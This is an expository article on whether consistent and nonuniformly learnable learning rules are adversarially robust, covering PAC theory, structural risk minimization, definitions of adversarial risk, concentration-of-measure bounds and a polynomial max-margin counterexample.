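# Are consistent and nonuniformly learnable learning rules adversarially robust?

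## What do consistent, nonuniformly learnable and adversarially robust mean?

A learning rule takes a sample of labelled examples and returns a predictor. Consistency and nonuniform learnability are two of several guarantees in learning theory that the predictor will become accurate as the sample grows. The question is whether they also protect the predictor against small, deliberate changes to its inputs.

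Vapnik and Chervonenkis laid the foundations of statistical learning theory around 1970, and Valiant recast the subject for computer science in 1984. They studied how accurately a predictor performs on new data from the same source as its training data. Attacks on predictors, and robustness to them, became a large research subject only decades later. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, trace much of the interest to a paper in which Szegedy and colleagues showed pairs of images that look the same to a person but receive different labels from a neural network. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Whether the older theory is relevant to such inputs depends on exact definitions, and some of the terms have more than one meaning.

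### Rules, classes and risk

Suppose a sensor returns a number x between 0 and 1, and an alarm should sound when x reaches an unknown cutoff. Label 1 means "alarm" and label 0 means "no alarm". A *hypothesis class* is the set of predictors that a learning rule chooses from or competes with. A natural class here is the set of threshold predictors h_a, one for each number a, where h_a outputs 1 when x ≥ a and 0 otherwise. The learner receives examples (x, y) drawn independently from a distribution D that it does not know. The *standard risk* of a predictor is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from D. If readings are uniform on [0, 1] and the true cutoff is 0.5, then h_0.6 has standard risk 0.1, because it mislabels only the readings from 0.5 up to 0.6.

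*Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) picks from the class a hypothesis with the fewest training errors. On noiseless threshold data, any cutoff between the largest reading labelled 0 and the smallest reading labelled 1 qualifies. Suppose two intervals, one just below the true cutoff and one just above it, each contain a fresh reading with probability ε. If the sample includes a reading from each interval, ERM's cutoff lies in one of them, so its risk is at most ε. The chance that m examples all miss a given interval is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm), so the chance of missing either one is at most 2e^(−εm). This is at most δ once m reaches ln(2/δ)/ε, whatever the true cutoff and D are. For a risk of at most 5 percent with 99 percent confidence, 106 examples are enough.

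Thresholds are easy to learn because they can fit few labellings. The *VC dimension* d of a class is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single reading either label, but they can never output 1 on the smaller of two readings and 0 on the larger, so d = 1. Straight-line separators in the plane can produce every labelling of three suitably placed points, but not of any four points, so d = 3. The number of adjustable parameters is a poor guide to d. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the example of the sine curves x ↦ sin(αx), which have a single parameter α but infinite VC dimension.

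### Three guarantees, three orders of quantifiers

The main guarantees all require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the standard risk of the rule's output is at most the standard risk of a comparison hypothesis h plus ε. Here δ is the tolerated chance of an unlucky sample. The guarantees differ in what the required sample size m may depend on, or equivalently in how late "there exists m" appears among the "for every" quantifiers in the definition.

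| Guarantee | Order, once the rule, ε and δ are in place | The sample size may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| PAC learnability | there is an m, for every h, for every D | ε, δ |
| Nonuniform learnability | for every h, there is an m, for every D | ε, δ, h |
| Consistency | for every h, for every D, there is an m | ε, δ, h, D |

PAC (probably approximately correct) learnability and nonuniform learnability are properties of a class, which is learnable if some rule achieves the guarantee for every h in it. Consistency is a property of a rule. In its usual form, h ranges over all predictors, so the rule's standard risk converges to the best possible. In the standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) treat nonuniform learnability and consistency in one chapter as successively weaker versions of PAC learnability.

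Devale, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning*, similarly write the notions as orders of quantifiers. This scheme also allows a fourth notion, in which the sample size may depend on how the inputs are distributed but not on how they are labelled. Hanneke, Moran and Thiessen (2025) study it in *Marginal-Nonuniform PAC Learnability*. It suits a fixed archive of data whose labelling task comes later. It is easy to confuse with the older notion because both names contain "nonuniform", which refers to dependence on the hypothesis when used without further qualification.

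Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) showed that a class of binary classifiers is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension d is finite. The argument for the "only if" direction comes up again with nonuniform learning. If d is infinite, then for every m the class can label some set of 2m points in every possible way. Let D be uniform on those points. A sample of m examples leaves at least half of them unseen, and no rule can do better than guess on the unseen points, because every way of labeling them is consistent with some hypothesis in the class that also fits the sample.

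When d is finite, it also determines how fast the error can shrink as the number of examples n grows. In the *realizable* case, where the class contains hypotheses with zero or arbitrarily small risk, the best achievable worst-case error is of order d/n (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020, *A Theory of Universal Learning*). In the *agnostic* case, which drops this assumption, the excess error over the best hypothesis is of order √(d/n).

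### Nonuniform learnability and structural risk minimization

Benedek and Itai introduced nonuniform learning in papers of 1988 and 1994. *A Theory of Universal Learning* restates their definition for the realizable case. It requires that, for each hypothesis h in the class, the worst expected error over all distributions on which h makes no mistakes tend to zero as the sample grows. The sample size needed to guarantee a given expected error can therefore depend on h, but not on the distribution.

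The textbook definition drops the realizability assumption and lets m depend on the hypothesis the learner is compared with. Devale and colleagues warn that their own agnostic scheme does not quite meet this definition, because its constants depend on the conditional distribution of the labels. The table and the claims about robustness use the textbook definition.

Benedek and Itai also proved that a class of binary classifiers is nonuniformly learnable if and only if it is a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension. To prove the "only if" direction, suppose a rule learns the class nonuniformly, and let H_n contain every hypothesis for which n examples are enough for the rule to reach risk 1/8 with probability 6/7. Every hypothesis is in some H_n, so the class is the union of the H_n. Each H_n has finite VC dimension because, by the guessing argument above, no rule can reach that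 risk with that probability from n examples for every hypothesis in a class that can label some 2n points in every way.

Polynomial classifiers on the real line are the usual example of a class that is nonuniformly learnable but not PAC learnable. Let H_n contain the classifiers that output the sign of a polynomial of degree at most n. Its VC dimension is n + 1. The union over all degrees has infinite VC dimension, since a polynomial of degree at most k − 1 can pass through any k points with distinct inputs and so can give them any labels. The class of all polynomial classifiers is therefore not PAC learnable, but it is a countable union of PAC learnable classes.

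The other direction of the theorem needs a rule that works, and *structural risk minimization* (SRM), which Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed in 1974, is that rule. The user first splits the class into parts H_1, H_2 and so on, each with a finite VC dimension d_n, and gives each part a weight w(n), with weights that sum to at most 1. The choice w(n) = 2^(−n) will do. SRM then returns the hypothesis with the smallest value of

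training error + c · √( (d_n + ln(1/w(n)) + ln(1/δ)) / m ),

where n is the index of the part that contains the hypothesis (if several do, the one with the smallest penalty) and c is a constant. The second term is a penalty for belonging to a rich part of the class.

The penalty is chosen so that, with probability at least 1 − w(n)δ, it bounds the gap between training error and standard risk for every hypothesis in H_n at once. The weights sum to at most 1, so all of these bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, the risk of SRM's output is at most its training error plus its penalty. SRM minimizes this sum, so it is no larger than the sum for any other hypothesis h, which is at most the risk of h plus twice the penalty of h. For a fixed h, the penalty shrinks like 1/√m, at a speed that depends on where h is in the sequence but not on D.

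To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that c = 1, δ = 0.05, and the best polynomial of degree 1 gets 10 of 100 examples wrong, while some polynomial of degree 9 gets none wrong. The penalties are about 0.24 and 0.44, so the scores are 0.34 and 0.44, and SRM chooses degree 1. With 10,000 examples and the same error rates, the penalties drop to about 0.02 and 0.04 and the scores to 0.12 and 0.04, so SRM switches to degree 9, which ERM would have chosen both times.

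SRM needs only a few more examples than a learner who knows the right degree in advance. If H_n has VC dimension n, the number of extra examples grows only with log n (and with 1/ε²). ERM can be consistent on some classes of infinite VC dimension, but Sterkenburg proves that, unlike SRM, it never learns such a class nonuniformly.

Unlike PAC learnability, SRM's guarantee does not tell the learner in advance how much data to collect, because the sufficient sample size depends on the best hypothesis, which the learner is trying to find. After training, however, the learner can compute a bound on the returned predictor's standard risk, which with high probability is at most the training error plus the penalty. The guarantee also does not cover the class of all binary functions on an infinite domain. That class is not a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension, so no rule learns it nonuniformly.

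### The memorizing rule

Consistency does not require even the computable bound. For example, the rule that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David named Memorize is consistent on a countable domain, such as the whole numbers. It stores its training data and returns the majority label seen at a point if that point is in the sample, and 0 otherwise. Memorize is consistent because, for any distribution D, some finite set of points has nearly all the probability, and a large enough sample will contain each of those points many times.

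The sample size Memorize needs depends on D. Let every true label be 1 and let D be uniform on the first million whole numbers. After 1,000 examples, Memorize has seen at most a thousandth of the points and still answers 0 on the rest, so its standard risk is about 0.999. Any other sample size fails in the same way if D is spread over enough points. The target is "always 1" in every case, so Memorize does not nonuniformly learn even the class containing only that predictor, although learning that class requires no data. According to Sterkenburg, the textbook presents the example as a reason to doubt that consistency guarantees are of much use.

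Their second reason is that consistency is easy to add. On a countable domain, a combined rule can run any nonuniform learner and compute its bound on the risk. It keeps the learner's predictor if the bound is small enough and returns Memorize's answer otherwise. This rule is consistent for all functions on the domain, but the change does not improve its ability to generalize.

On an uncountable domain, Memorize loses consistency too. If readings are spread continuously over [0, 1], a new reading almost never matches a stored one, so the rule outputs 0 nearly always, however much data it has. A nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts the majority label among the k training points closest to the input, is consistent on such domains if k grows at a suitable pace with the sample size. But consistency doesn't guarantee how fast the error falls. Bousquet and colleagues restate a classical result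 that, for any rule and any error rate that tends to zero, however slowly, some realizable distribution keeps the rule's expected error at or above that rate for infinitely many sample sizes.

The table is not a ranking by speed. The same paper contains classes that some rule learns exponentially fast on every realizable distribution but that are not nonuniformly learnable. It also notes that some countable unions of classes of finite VC dimension can force arbitrarily slow learning on particular distributions.

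### The other meaning of "consistent"

Texts on PAC learning often call a hypothesis "consistent" if it makes no training errors. For instance, *On Weak Learning* (Helmbold and Warmuth, 1992) uses "consistency oracles", which decide whether some concept in the class agrees with every example in a given set. It is better to say that a hypothesis with no training errors *fits the sample*, and to keep "consistent" for convergence of the standard risk.

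Neither property implies the other. On continuous readings with noiseless labels, Memorize fits every sample perfectly, but its risk never improves. On noisy data, a nearest-neighbour rule whose k grows suitably converges to the best possible risk, but its predictions differ from many training labels because the majority vote overrides the noisy ones. "Consistent learners are not robust" can therefore mean two unrelated things, one about the limit of infinite data and one about zero training error.

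### What counts as a robust error

None of the guarantees so far refers to altered inputs, but Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2022), in *An Analytic Framework for Robust Training of Artificial Neural Networks*, claim that a rule which learns a class nonuniformly is robust. Testing this claim requires a model of the adversary. The *perturbation set* U(x) of an input x contains the inputs that an adversary may substitute for x. It is often a ball of radius r around x, such as all sensor readings within r of x or all bit strings that differ from x in at most r places. The adversary acts after training, sees the predictor, and may pick the worst point in U(x).

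Worst in what sense? Write h for the predictor, c for the function that gives true labels and x′ for the substituted point. Diochnos and colleagues sort the definitions in use by what they compare h(x′) with:

- *Prediction change*: h(x′) differs from h(x). The true label plays no part.
- *Corrupted instance*: h(x′) differs from c(x), the true label of the original point.
- *Error region*: h(x′) differs from c(x′), the true label of the perturbed point.

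Each risk is the probability that U(x) contains at least one x′ of the stated kind. The sensor example shows how much the three risks can differ. Suppose readings are uniform on [0, 1], the true cutoff is 0.5 and the adversary's radius is 0.05.

| Predictor | Standard risk | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
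| Cutoff at 0.5 (the truth) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Three individual readings explain the top row. At x = 0.62, the adversary can move the reading to 0.58, where h wrongly switches to 0, so all three definitions count an error. At x = 0.52, h wrongly answers 0 and gives the same answer throughout the ball, so prediction change counts no error but the other two definitions do. At x = 0.47, h correctly answers 0, and it still answers 0 if the adversary moves the reading to 0.51. The true label at 0.51 is 1, so only the error-region definition counts an error.

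The best predictor in the rows below depends on the measure. Under the prediction-change measure, no predictor does better than a constant one, even if its answer is wrong. Under the error-region measure, the true labeling always has zero risk. Under the corrupted-instance measure, even the true labeling has risk 0.10, and no other predictor could do better. This is because a reading just under 0.5 and another 0.1 above it have different true labels, yet the adversary can move both to their midpoint, where any predictor must mislabel one of them.

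All three definitions coincide if the true label does not change inside U(x) and h is correct on x. The first condition alone makes the corrupted-instance and error-region errors agree. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, considers this first condition generally sound for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs whose classes, such as boats and dogs, lie far apart. It is less safe for the handwritten digits of MNIST, where a few strokes can turn some digits into an eight.

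Of the two measures that involve the true labels, Gourdeau calls corrupted instance "constant-in-the-ball" and error region "exact-in-the-ball". The constant-in-the-ball measure favours stability, possibly with some loss of accuracy. If the adversary can reach the whole domain, the best predictor under this measure is a constant. The exact-in-the-ball measure instead requires the learner to recover the target exactly. One can estimate corrupted-instance risk from a labelled test set, which supplies c(x), by searching each ball for a point where h's prediction differs from c(x). Estimating error-region risk requires true labels at perturbed points that nobody has sampled.

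Diochnos and colleagues argue for the error-region version as the default because only it guarantees that the adversary has caused an actual misclassification. Work on robust training and on nearest-neighbour rules mostly uses the corrupted-instance version. *Robust risk*, without qualification, means the corrupted-instance version, which is the probability that some point of U(x) receives a label other than the true label of x. Because U(x) contains x, robust risk is never smaller than standard risk. Some theorems on the difficulty of robust learning hold for only one of the two measures.

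### Consistency for robust accuracy

A robust counterpart of consistency should not be defined by requiring a rule to become robust wherever the *Bayes optimal classifier*, the most accurate predictor, is robust, because that classifier can have lower robust accuracy than another predictor. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) gives an example in which inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the probability of a positive label oscillates around one half so quickly that every ball of radius r contains some inputs that are more likely to be positive and others that are more likely to be negative. The Bayes optimal classifier changes its prediction with each oscillation, so its robust accuracy is zero. A predictor that always answers "positive" has a robust accuracy of one half, because it is right half the time and the adversary cannot change its answer.

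The benchmark should therefore be the best robust accuracy that any predictor attains at radius r, where robust accuracy is one minus robust risk. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri write A_r for the robust accuracy of a given predictor (their word for it is "astuteness") and A*_r for the best possible value. A rule is *r-consistent* if, for every distribution D, every ε and δ between 0 and 1, and every γ between 0 and r, there is a sample size beyond which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

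A_(r−γ) of the rule's output ≥ A*_r − ε.

As with ordinary consistency, the sample size may depend on D.

The slack γ means that the rule faces a slightly weaker adversary than the benchmark does. Without it, a rule could fail the definition because its boundary was slightly misplaced. Suppose half of all readings are 0.4, with label 0, and half are 0.601, with label 1, and let r = 0.1. The adversary can raise the first kind to 0.5 and lower the second to 0.501, so a threshold protects both only if its cutoff is above 0.5 and no higher than 0.501. A rule that chooses a cutoff of 0.497 has robust risk one half at radius 0.1, because the adversary can push every reading of 0.4 across the cutoff. Against the weaker adversary with radius 0.09, its robust risk is zero.

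An r-consistent rule need not be consistent. In the earlier example with uniform readings, a true cutoff of 0.5 and r = 0.05, the best robust accuracy is 0.90. A cutoff at 0.55 also attains 0.90, since the adversary succeeds only on readings from 0.5 up to 0.6. A rule that returned 0.55 at every sample size would therefore meet the r-consistency condition on this distribution, but its standard risk would stay at 0.05. But on *r-separated* distributions, where points with different labels always lie more than 2r apart, the best robust accuracy is 1, so a rule that approaches it must also drive its standard risk to zero.

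## Can a rule's error vanish while it stays fully vulnerable?

Even on r-separated data, a rule's standard risk can approach zero as the sample grows, or equal zero at every sample size, while an adversary can still fool its predictor on every input.

A rule's error can vanish while the rule stays fully vulnerable, because standard risk depends only on whether each input itself is mislabeled, while robust risk depends on the worst point near each input. A predictor's *error region* E is the set of inputs it mislabels, and its standard risk is the probability of E. An adversary with radius r can reach E from any point within distance r of it. These points form the *r-expansion* of E, and the probability of this expansion is the error-region risk. This risk can be high even when E has tiny probability, if most inputs lie within distance r of E.

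For the corrupted-instance version, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) prove in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* that, with two labels, robust risk exactly equals standard risk plus the probability that the predictor is right about x but gives the other label somewhere within r of x. The second term behaves like r times the perimeter of the region where the predictor outputs 1, weighted by how much data lies along it. A PAC guarantee limits only the first term, and a region can have almost no area while its border still runs close to every input.

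### A class of two functions

Suppose inputs are uniform on [0, 1], every true label is 0, and the adversary can move an input by up to r = 0.05. The class contains the constant function 0 and a function g that outputs 1 at the ten points 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95 and 0 everywhere else. The learning rule is ERM, with ties in training error broken in favor of g.

This rule PAC-learns the class. Two functions cannot produce all four labellings of two points, so d = 1, and any ERM learns such a class however it breaks ties. For example, suppose the true label is always 0 and the inputs come from another distribution, which gives the grid a probability above ε. A single training input on the grid makes ERM reject g. The calculation is the same as for thresholds, except that the sample has to hit one region instead of two, so 93 examples are enough for a risk of at most 5 percent with 99 percent confidence.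 The rule therefore also meets the weaker nonuniform guarantee.

Under the uniform distribution, a training input falls exactly on the grid with probability zero, so both functions fit the sample and the rule returns g at every sample size. The standard risk of g is 0. But every number in [0, 1] is within 0.05 of a grid point. For instance, the adversary can move 0.32 to 0.35, where g outputs 1, although the true label is 0 at both points. The robust risk of g is therefore 1, and more data never lowers it. All three definitions of an adversarial error agree here.

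The slack in the definition of r-consistency doesn't make the rule r-consistent either. An adversary with radius 0.04 can still move 80 percent of the inputs onto the grid, while the best possible robust accuracy at radius 0.05 is 1.

The constant 0 is in the class and attains that accuracy, and no adversary can fool it at any radius. The vulnerability therefore comes from how this rule breaks ties, which the PAC guarantee does not specify. Robust ERM would reject g at the first example. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) proves more generally that robust ERM succeeds when a finite set of classifiers contains a robust one for every distribution in the task.

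### The objection that the grid has probability zero

The classifier g differs from the truth only on a set that no sample will ever hit, but Bungert and colleagues point out that two classifiers that differ in this way can have different robust risks, even though their standard risks are always the same. One could redefine the adversary so that it must ignore sets of probability zero under the data distribution, but this would exclude attacks that move inputs to places where no data lies, which a real adversary is free to use. In an example of theirs, half of the inputs lie at −1, with label 0, and half at 1, with label 1. An adversary with radius 1.5 can move both kinds to the point 0, so every classifier has a robust risk of at least one half. The redefined adversary cannot use the point 0, because no data lies there, so a cutoff anywhere between −1 and 1 has zero risk.

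A better reply gives the errors positive probability. Let g_n output 1 on ten intervals, each of length 1/(10n) and centred on a grid point, and consider a rule that returns g_n after n examples. Its standard risk is 1/n, which tends to zero, but its robust risk is still 1 at every n because the intervals contain the old grid points. Ignoring sets of probability zero no longer lowers the robust risk, since the adversary can reach a set of positive probability from every input.

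Random noise of the same size is almost harmless to g_n. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) compares loss on clean inputs, under random noise, and under the worst perturbation. For g_1000 and any input at least 0.05 from the ends of the range, a uniformly random shift of up to 0.05 moves the input into one of the intervals with probability exactly 1/1000, whereas an adversary who picks the shift always succeeds.

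A rule that returns g_n whatever the data may seem contrived. An ERM choosing between the constant 0 and g_n would reject g_n about 63 percent of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of n examples lands in a region of probability 1/n. But the example works for ERM if the class contains the constant 0 and g_2, g_3, g_4 and so on, and ERM breaks ties in favour of the widest intervals. The regions where these functions output 1 are nested, so the class still has d = 1 and any ERM still learns it.

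Given a sample whose labels are all zero, this ERM returns the g_k with the widest intervals that contain no training input. With probability 1, no input falls exactly on the grid, so such a k exists. The risk 1/k can exceed ε only if all n training inputs miss the smallest region in the class whose probability is above ε, which has probability at most e^(−εn). So 93 examples again suffice for 5 percent risk with 99 percent confidence. The predictor fits every sample, and its risk is positive at every sample size but tends to zero, yet the adversary still succeeds on every input.

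### Error regions in high dimension

These errors do so much harm because they are spread evenly along the line. If the errors of g_n formed a single interval of length 1/n, an adversary with radius 0.05 could exploit them on at most a fraction 0.1 + 1/n of the inputs. For some high-dimensional distributions, no arrangement of the errors limits the harm in this way.

Suppose inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, and a predictor errs on a *half-space*, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, with probability 1 percent. The coordinate perpendicular to the boundary follows a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, which exceeds 2.33 with probability 1 percent, so the boundary is 2.33 units from the centre whatever the number of dimensions. The typical length of an input grows like √n in n dimensions and is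 about 55 here. The adversary can therefore move half of all inputs into the error region with changes of at most 2.33, about 4 percent of an input's typical length. In three dimensions the typical length is only 1.7, so a change of 2.33 would be larger than a typical input. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) work through this example for a Gaussian with a tenth of the spread in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

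A different shape for the error region would not help. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, half-spaces expand more slowly than any other sets of the same probability. An error region of probability p therefore has an r-expansion of probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a one-dimensional standard Gaussian is below t. For p = 0.01, this minimum is 9 percent at r = 1, 50 percent at r = 2.33 and 99 percent at r = 4.65. Lowering the error helps only slowly. If the predictor errs on one input in a million, the boundary of the half-space moves out to 4.75, so a ten-thousandfold reduction in error roughly doubles the distance.

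Ford and colleagues applied the inequality to random noise around a single image, where the Gaussian assumption holds by construction. They tested five networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Given each network's error rate in noise, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error was close to the maximum the inequality allows. But this result is about noisy copies of images, and the distribution of clean images need not be close to Gaussian.

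Diochnos and colleagues prove similar bounds for inputs that are uniform over all strings of n bits, with an adversary who flips bits. They use the error-region definition, and the bounds hold for any classifier and any true labelling, as long as the initial error is at least the stated amount. Starting from an error of 1 percent, these numbers of flips are enough:

| Adversary's goal | Bound for every n | Limit for large n | Limit at n = 10,000 |
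|---|---|---|---|
| Error of 50 percent | 1.52√n | 1.17√n | 117 flips |
| Error of 99 percent | 3.04√n | 2.34√n | 234 flips |
| Error on every input (average number of flips) | 1.53√n | 1.17√n | 117 flips |

*Hamming balls*, such as the set of all strings with few ones, expand most slowly here. The number of ones in a random string of 10,000 bits has mean 5,000 and standard deviation 50, so 1 percent of strings have at most about 4,884 ones. Each allowed flip raises this cutoff by one, so about 117 flips bring it to 5,000 and cover half of all strings. Any other error region of the same size grows at least as fast. The theorem shows only that a bad string exists within this distance, and finding it could be computationally infeasible.

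*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends the argument to every distribution with strong *concentration of measure*, meaning that nearly all of the probability lies close to any set of probability at least one half. Let α(b) be the largest probability that can lie farther than b from such a set. If the standard risk is above α(b₁), an adversary with radius b₁ raises the error-region risk above one half. Otherwise, the inputs that the adversary can't move into the error region would have probability at least one half. The error region is farther than b₁ from those inputs, so its probability would be at most α(b₁), which contradicts the assumption. Increasing the radius by b₂ then raises the risk to at least 1 − α(b₂), because the inputs within b₁ of the error region have probability above one half.

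For a fixed dimension and radius, these bounds don't guarantee that a rule stays vulnerable as its error vanishes. The Gaussian minimum Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r) falls to zero as p does, so with enough data a rule's robust risk could also approach zero if its remaining errors were well placed. Keeping robust risk at 1 in the limit requires something like the grid. If the dimension also grows, the bounds allow error to vanish while the rule stays vulnerable. On strings of a million bits, an adversary can raise a predictor's error from one in a million to 50 percent by flipping at most 2,628 bits per input, or 0.26 percent of them.

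Nakkiran constructs another task in which error vanishes as the dimension grows. The label y is +1 or −1, and each of n coordinates equals y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise. A linear predictor adds up the coordinates and returns the sign of the sum. With 100,000 coordinates, the sum is typically about 2,000 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of about 316, so the sign is almost never wrong. But an adversary who can change each coordinate by up to 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000. This predictor's standard risk falls exponentially with n, but the robust risk of every linear predictor stays above a positive constant.

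This task also has a robust predictor, which rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding and so undoes all of the adversary's changes. But that predictor is not linear, and no rule restricted to linear predictors could succeed here. In the grid example, by contrast, the rule's class contained a robust predictor that the rule did not choose.

### When the bounds apply

The error-region bounds need a predictor that makes some errors, and a predictor with a flawless test result may still make some. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with a simple task. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the label identifies the sphere. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points. But an attack that moved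 points along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

This is roughly what the geometry predicts. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(1 − p)/√n for error rate p, or about 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. A second network, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, found a perfect solution with the same training and had no adversarial examples. When Gilmer and colleagues limited it to a million training points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but it did have adversarial examples. Bubeck and colleagues object that only particular classifiers are vulnerable, since a threshold on the length of the input solves the task robustly. They are right, so the experiment is better evidence about learning rules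 than about whether robust classifiers exist.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) counts changes of prediction instead of errors. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) restate its result in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. Their version assumes that the inputs of a class have a density of at most U on the cube [0, 1]^n, and that the predictor assigns less than half of the cube to that class. Then for at least 1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε) of those inputs, the predictor is either wrong or changes its answer within Euclidean distance ε. With ten classes, each spread evenly over its own tenth of the cube, U is 10, and the bound is 93 percent at ε = 1. For comparison, opposite corners of the cube are 55 apart in 3,072 dimensions. The bound applies even to the true labelling, but the true labelling's changed answers are correct at the new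 points.

The other condition is concentration, and real images may not satisfy it. A test is to search a dataset for an error region that expands slowly. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) did this with regions built from boxes, and Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) used half-spaces in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. On CIFAR-10, with an adversary who can change every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, a region containing about 5 percent of the images expanded to 18.1 percent with boxes and 6.3 percent with half-spaces. Because the search can only overestimate the slowest possible expansion, concentration forces an error rate of 5 percent up to 6.3 percent at most. Actual classifiers did far worse, and Bubeck and colleagues reported in 2018 that the best defence of the time had an accuracy below 50 percent on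 CIFAR-10 under perturbations of order 0.01.

I would not read the 6.3 percent as a level that a learning rule can reach.

A predictor that errs only inside the half-space must give the correct label everywhere else, and Prescott and colleagues leave open whether any rule can learn such a predictor. Their result does rule out concentration as the main explanation for why classifiers on these datasets are vulnerable. Human vision also suggests that concentration is not the main explanation, since people classify images with few errors and small changes rarely mislead them.

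Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that the existence of a robust classifier depends on whether the data occupy subsets of very small volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured such volumes for photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. They fitted a box around the images of each class and wrote its volume as e^(−λn). For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. The estimates are rough, because the method needs more images than pixel values and most of the images were altered copies. But a class confined to such a small volume must have a very high density U, which makes the bound for the cube negative and therefore uninformative.

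Attacks still needed a smaller change per colour value as resolution grew. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained an image network called EfficientNet on adversarial examples and recorded the mean squared change per colour value that was enough to fool it on 90 percent of the seed images. This fell from 0.000667 at 64 × 64 pixels to 0.0000219 at 400 × 400. The total Euclidean distance rose slightly, from about 2.9 to 3.2, while the number of colour values grew 39-fold. The concentration bounds cannot explain why the change per colour value fell, since their assumptions fail on these images, and it is still unknown whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

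## What does the polynomial counterexample show?

*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2021) gives an example in which a standard learning rule produces a fragile classifier from two training points on a line. Unlike the grid classifiers, the example doesn't depend on a tie-breaking rule that nobody would use in practice, and it is simpler than networks trained on images, which are too complicated for us to isolate a single cause. The example is sound, but the paper attributes the fragility to the way the predictors converge, and that explanation doesn't fit the example.

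### Two classifiers from two training points

The training set contains the input 0 with label minus and the input 1 with label plus. The learning rule is the *maximum-margin classifier*, also called a support vector classifier. It computes n + 1 features of an input, uses coefficients to combine them into a score, and predicts the sign of the score. It picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares among those that give a score of at least 1 at the plus point and at most −1 at the minus point. This puts the boundary in feature space as far as possible from the nearest training point.

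Barati and colleagues run this rule with two sets of features. Both sets can express every polynomial of degree at most n, so the hypothesis class is the same, and only the meaning of "smallest coefficients" differs.

The Bernstein features are the polynomials C(n, i) xⁱ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to n, where C(n, i) is the binomial coefficient. At x = 0 only the feature (1 − x)ⁿ is nonzero, and at x = 1 only xⁿ is. The rule therefore ignores the others and returns

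f_n(x) = xⁿ − (1 − x)ⁿ,

which is negative below 1/2 and positive above it for every n. An adversary has to move either training point by 0.5 to change its predicted label, and no classifier could protect both points better.

The Chebyshev features are easiest to describe with an angle t between 0 and π, defined by cos t = 2x − 1. The feature of degree i is then cos(it). At x = 1 the angle is 0 and every feature equals 1. At x = 0 the angle is π, so the features of even degree equal 1 and those of odd degree equal −1. Only odd degrees help to separate the two points, and they all help equally, so the cheapest solution gives them equal coefficients. For odd n there are (n + 1)/2 of them, and the classifier is

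g_n(x) = (2/(n + 1)) · (cos t + cos 3t + … + cos nt).

To add up the cosines, multiply the sum by 2 sin t. Each product 2 sin t · cos(kt) equals sin((k + 1)t) − sin((k − 1)t), so neighbouring terms cancel and only sin((n + 1)t) is left. Hence

g_n(x) = sin((n + 1)t) / ((n + 1) sin t).

The score changes sign n times, at the multiples of π/(n + 1) for t strictly between 0 and π. For n = 5 these angles are 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees, and the sign changes are at x ≈ 0.067, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.933. The classifier is correct near x = 1, but between 0.75 and 0.933 it predicts minus, although the nearest training point is labeled plus. At x = 0.85 its score is −0.23, while the Bernstein score is 0.44. Between 0.067 and 0.25 it makes the opposite error, predicting plus where the nearest training point is labeled minus. These two stretches cover 36.6 percent of the interval.

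The sign change nearest to x = 1 is at a distance of sin²(π/(2(n + 1))), which shrinks roughly like 2.5/(n + 1)².

| Degree n | Change that flips the Chebyshev prediction at x = 1 | Share of [0, 1] that disagrees with the nearest training label | Margin in feature space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.146 | 70.7% | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 36.6% | 1.73 |
| 7 | 0.038 | 59.9% | 2.00 |
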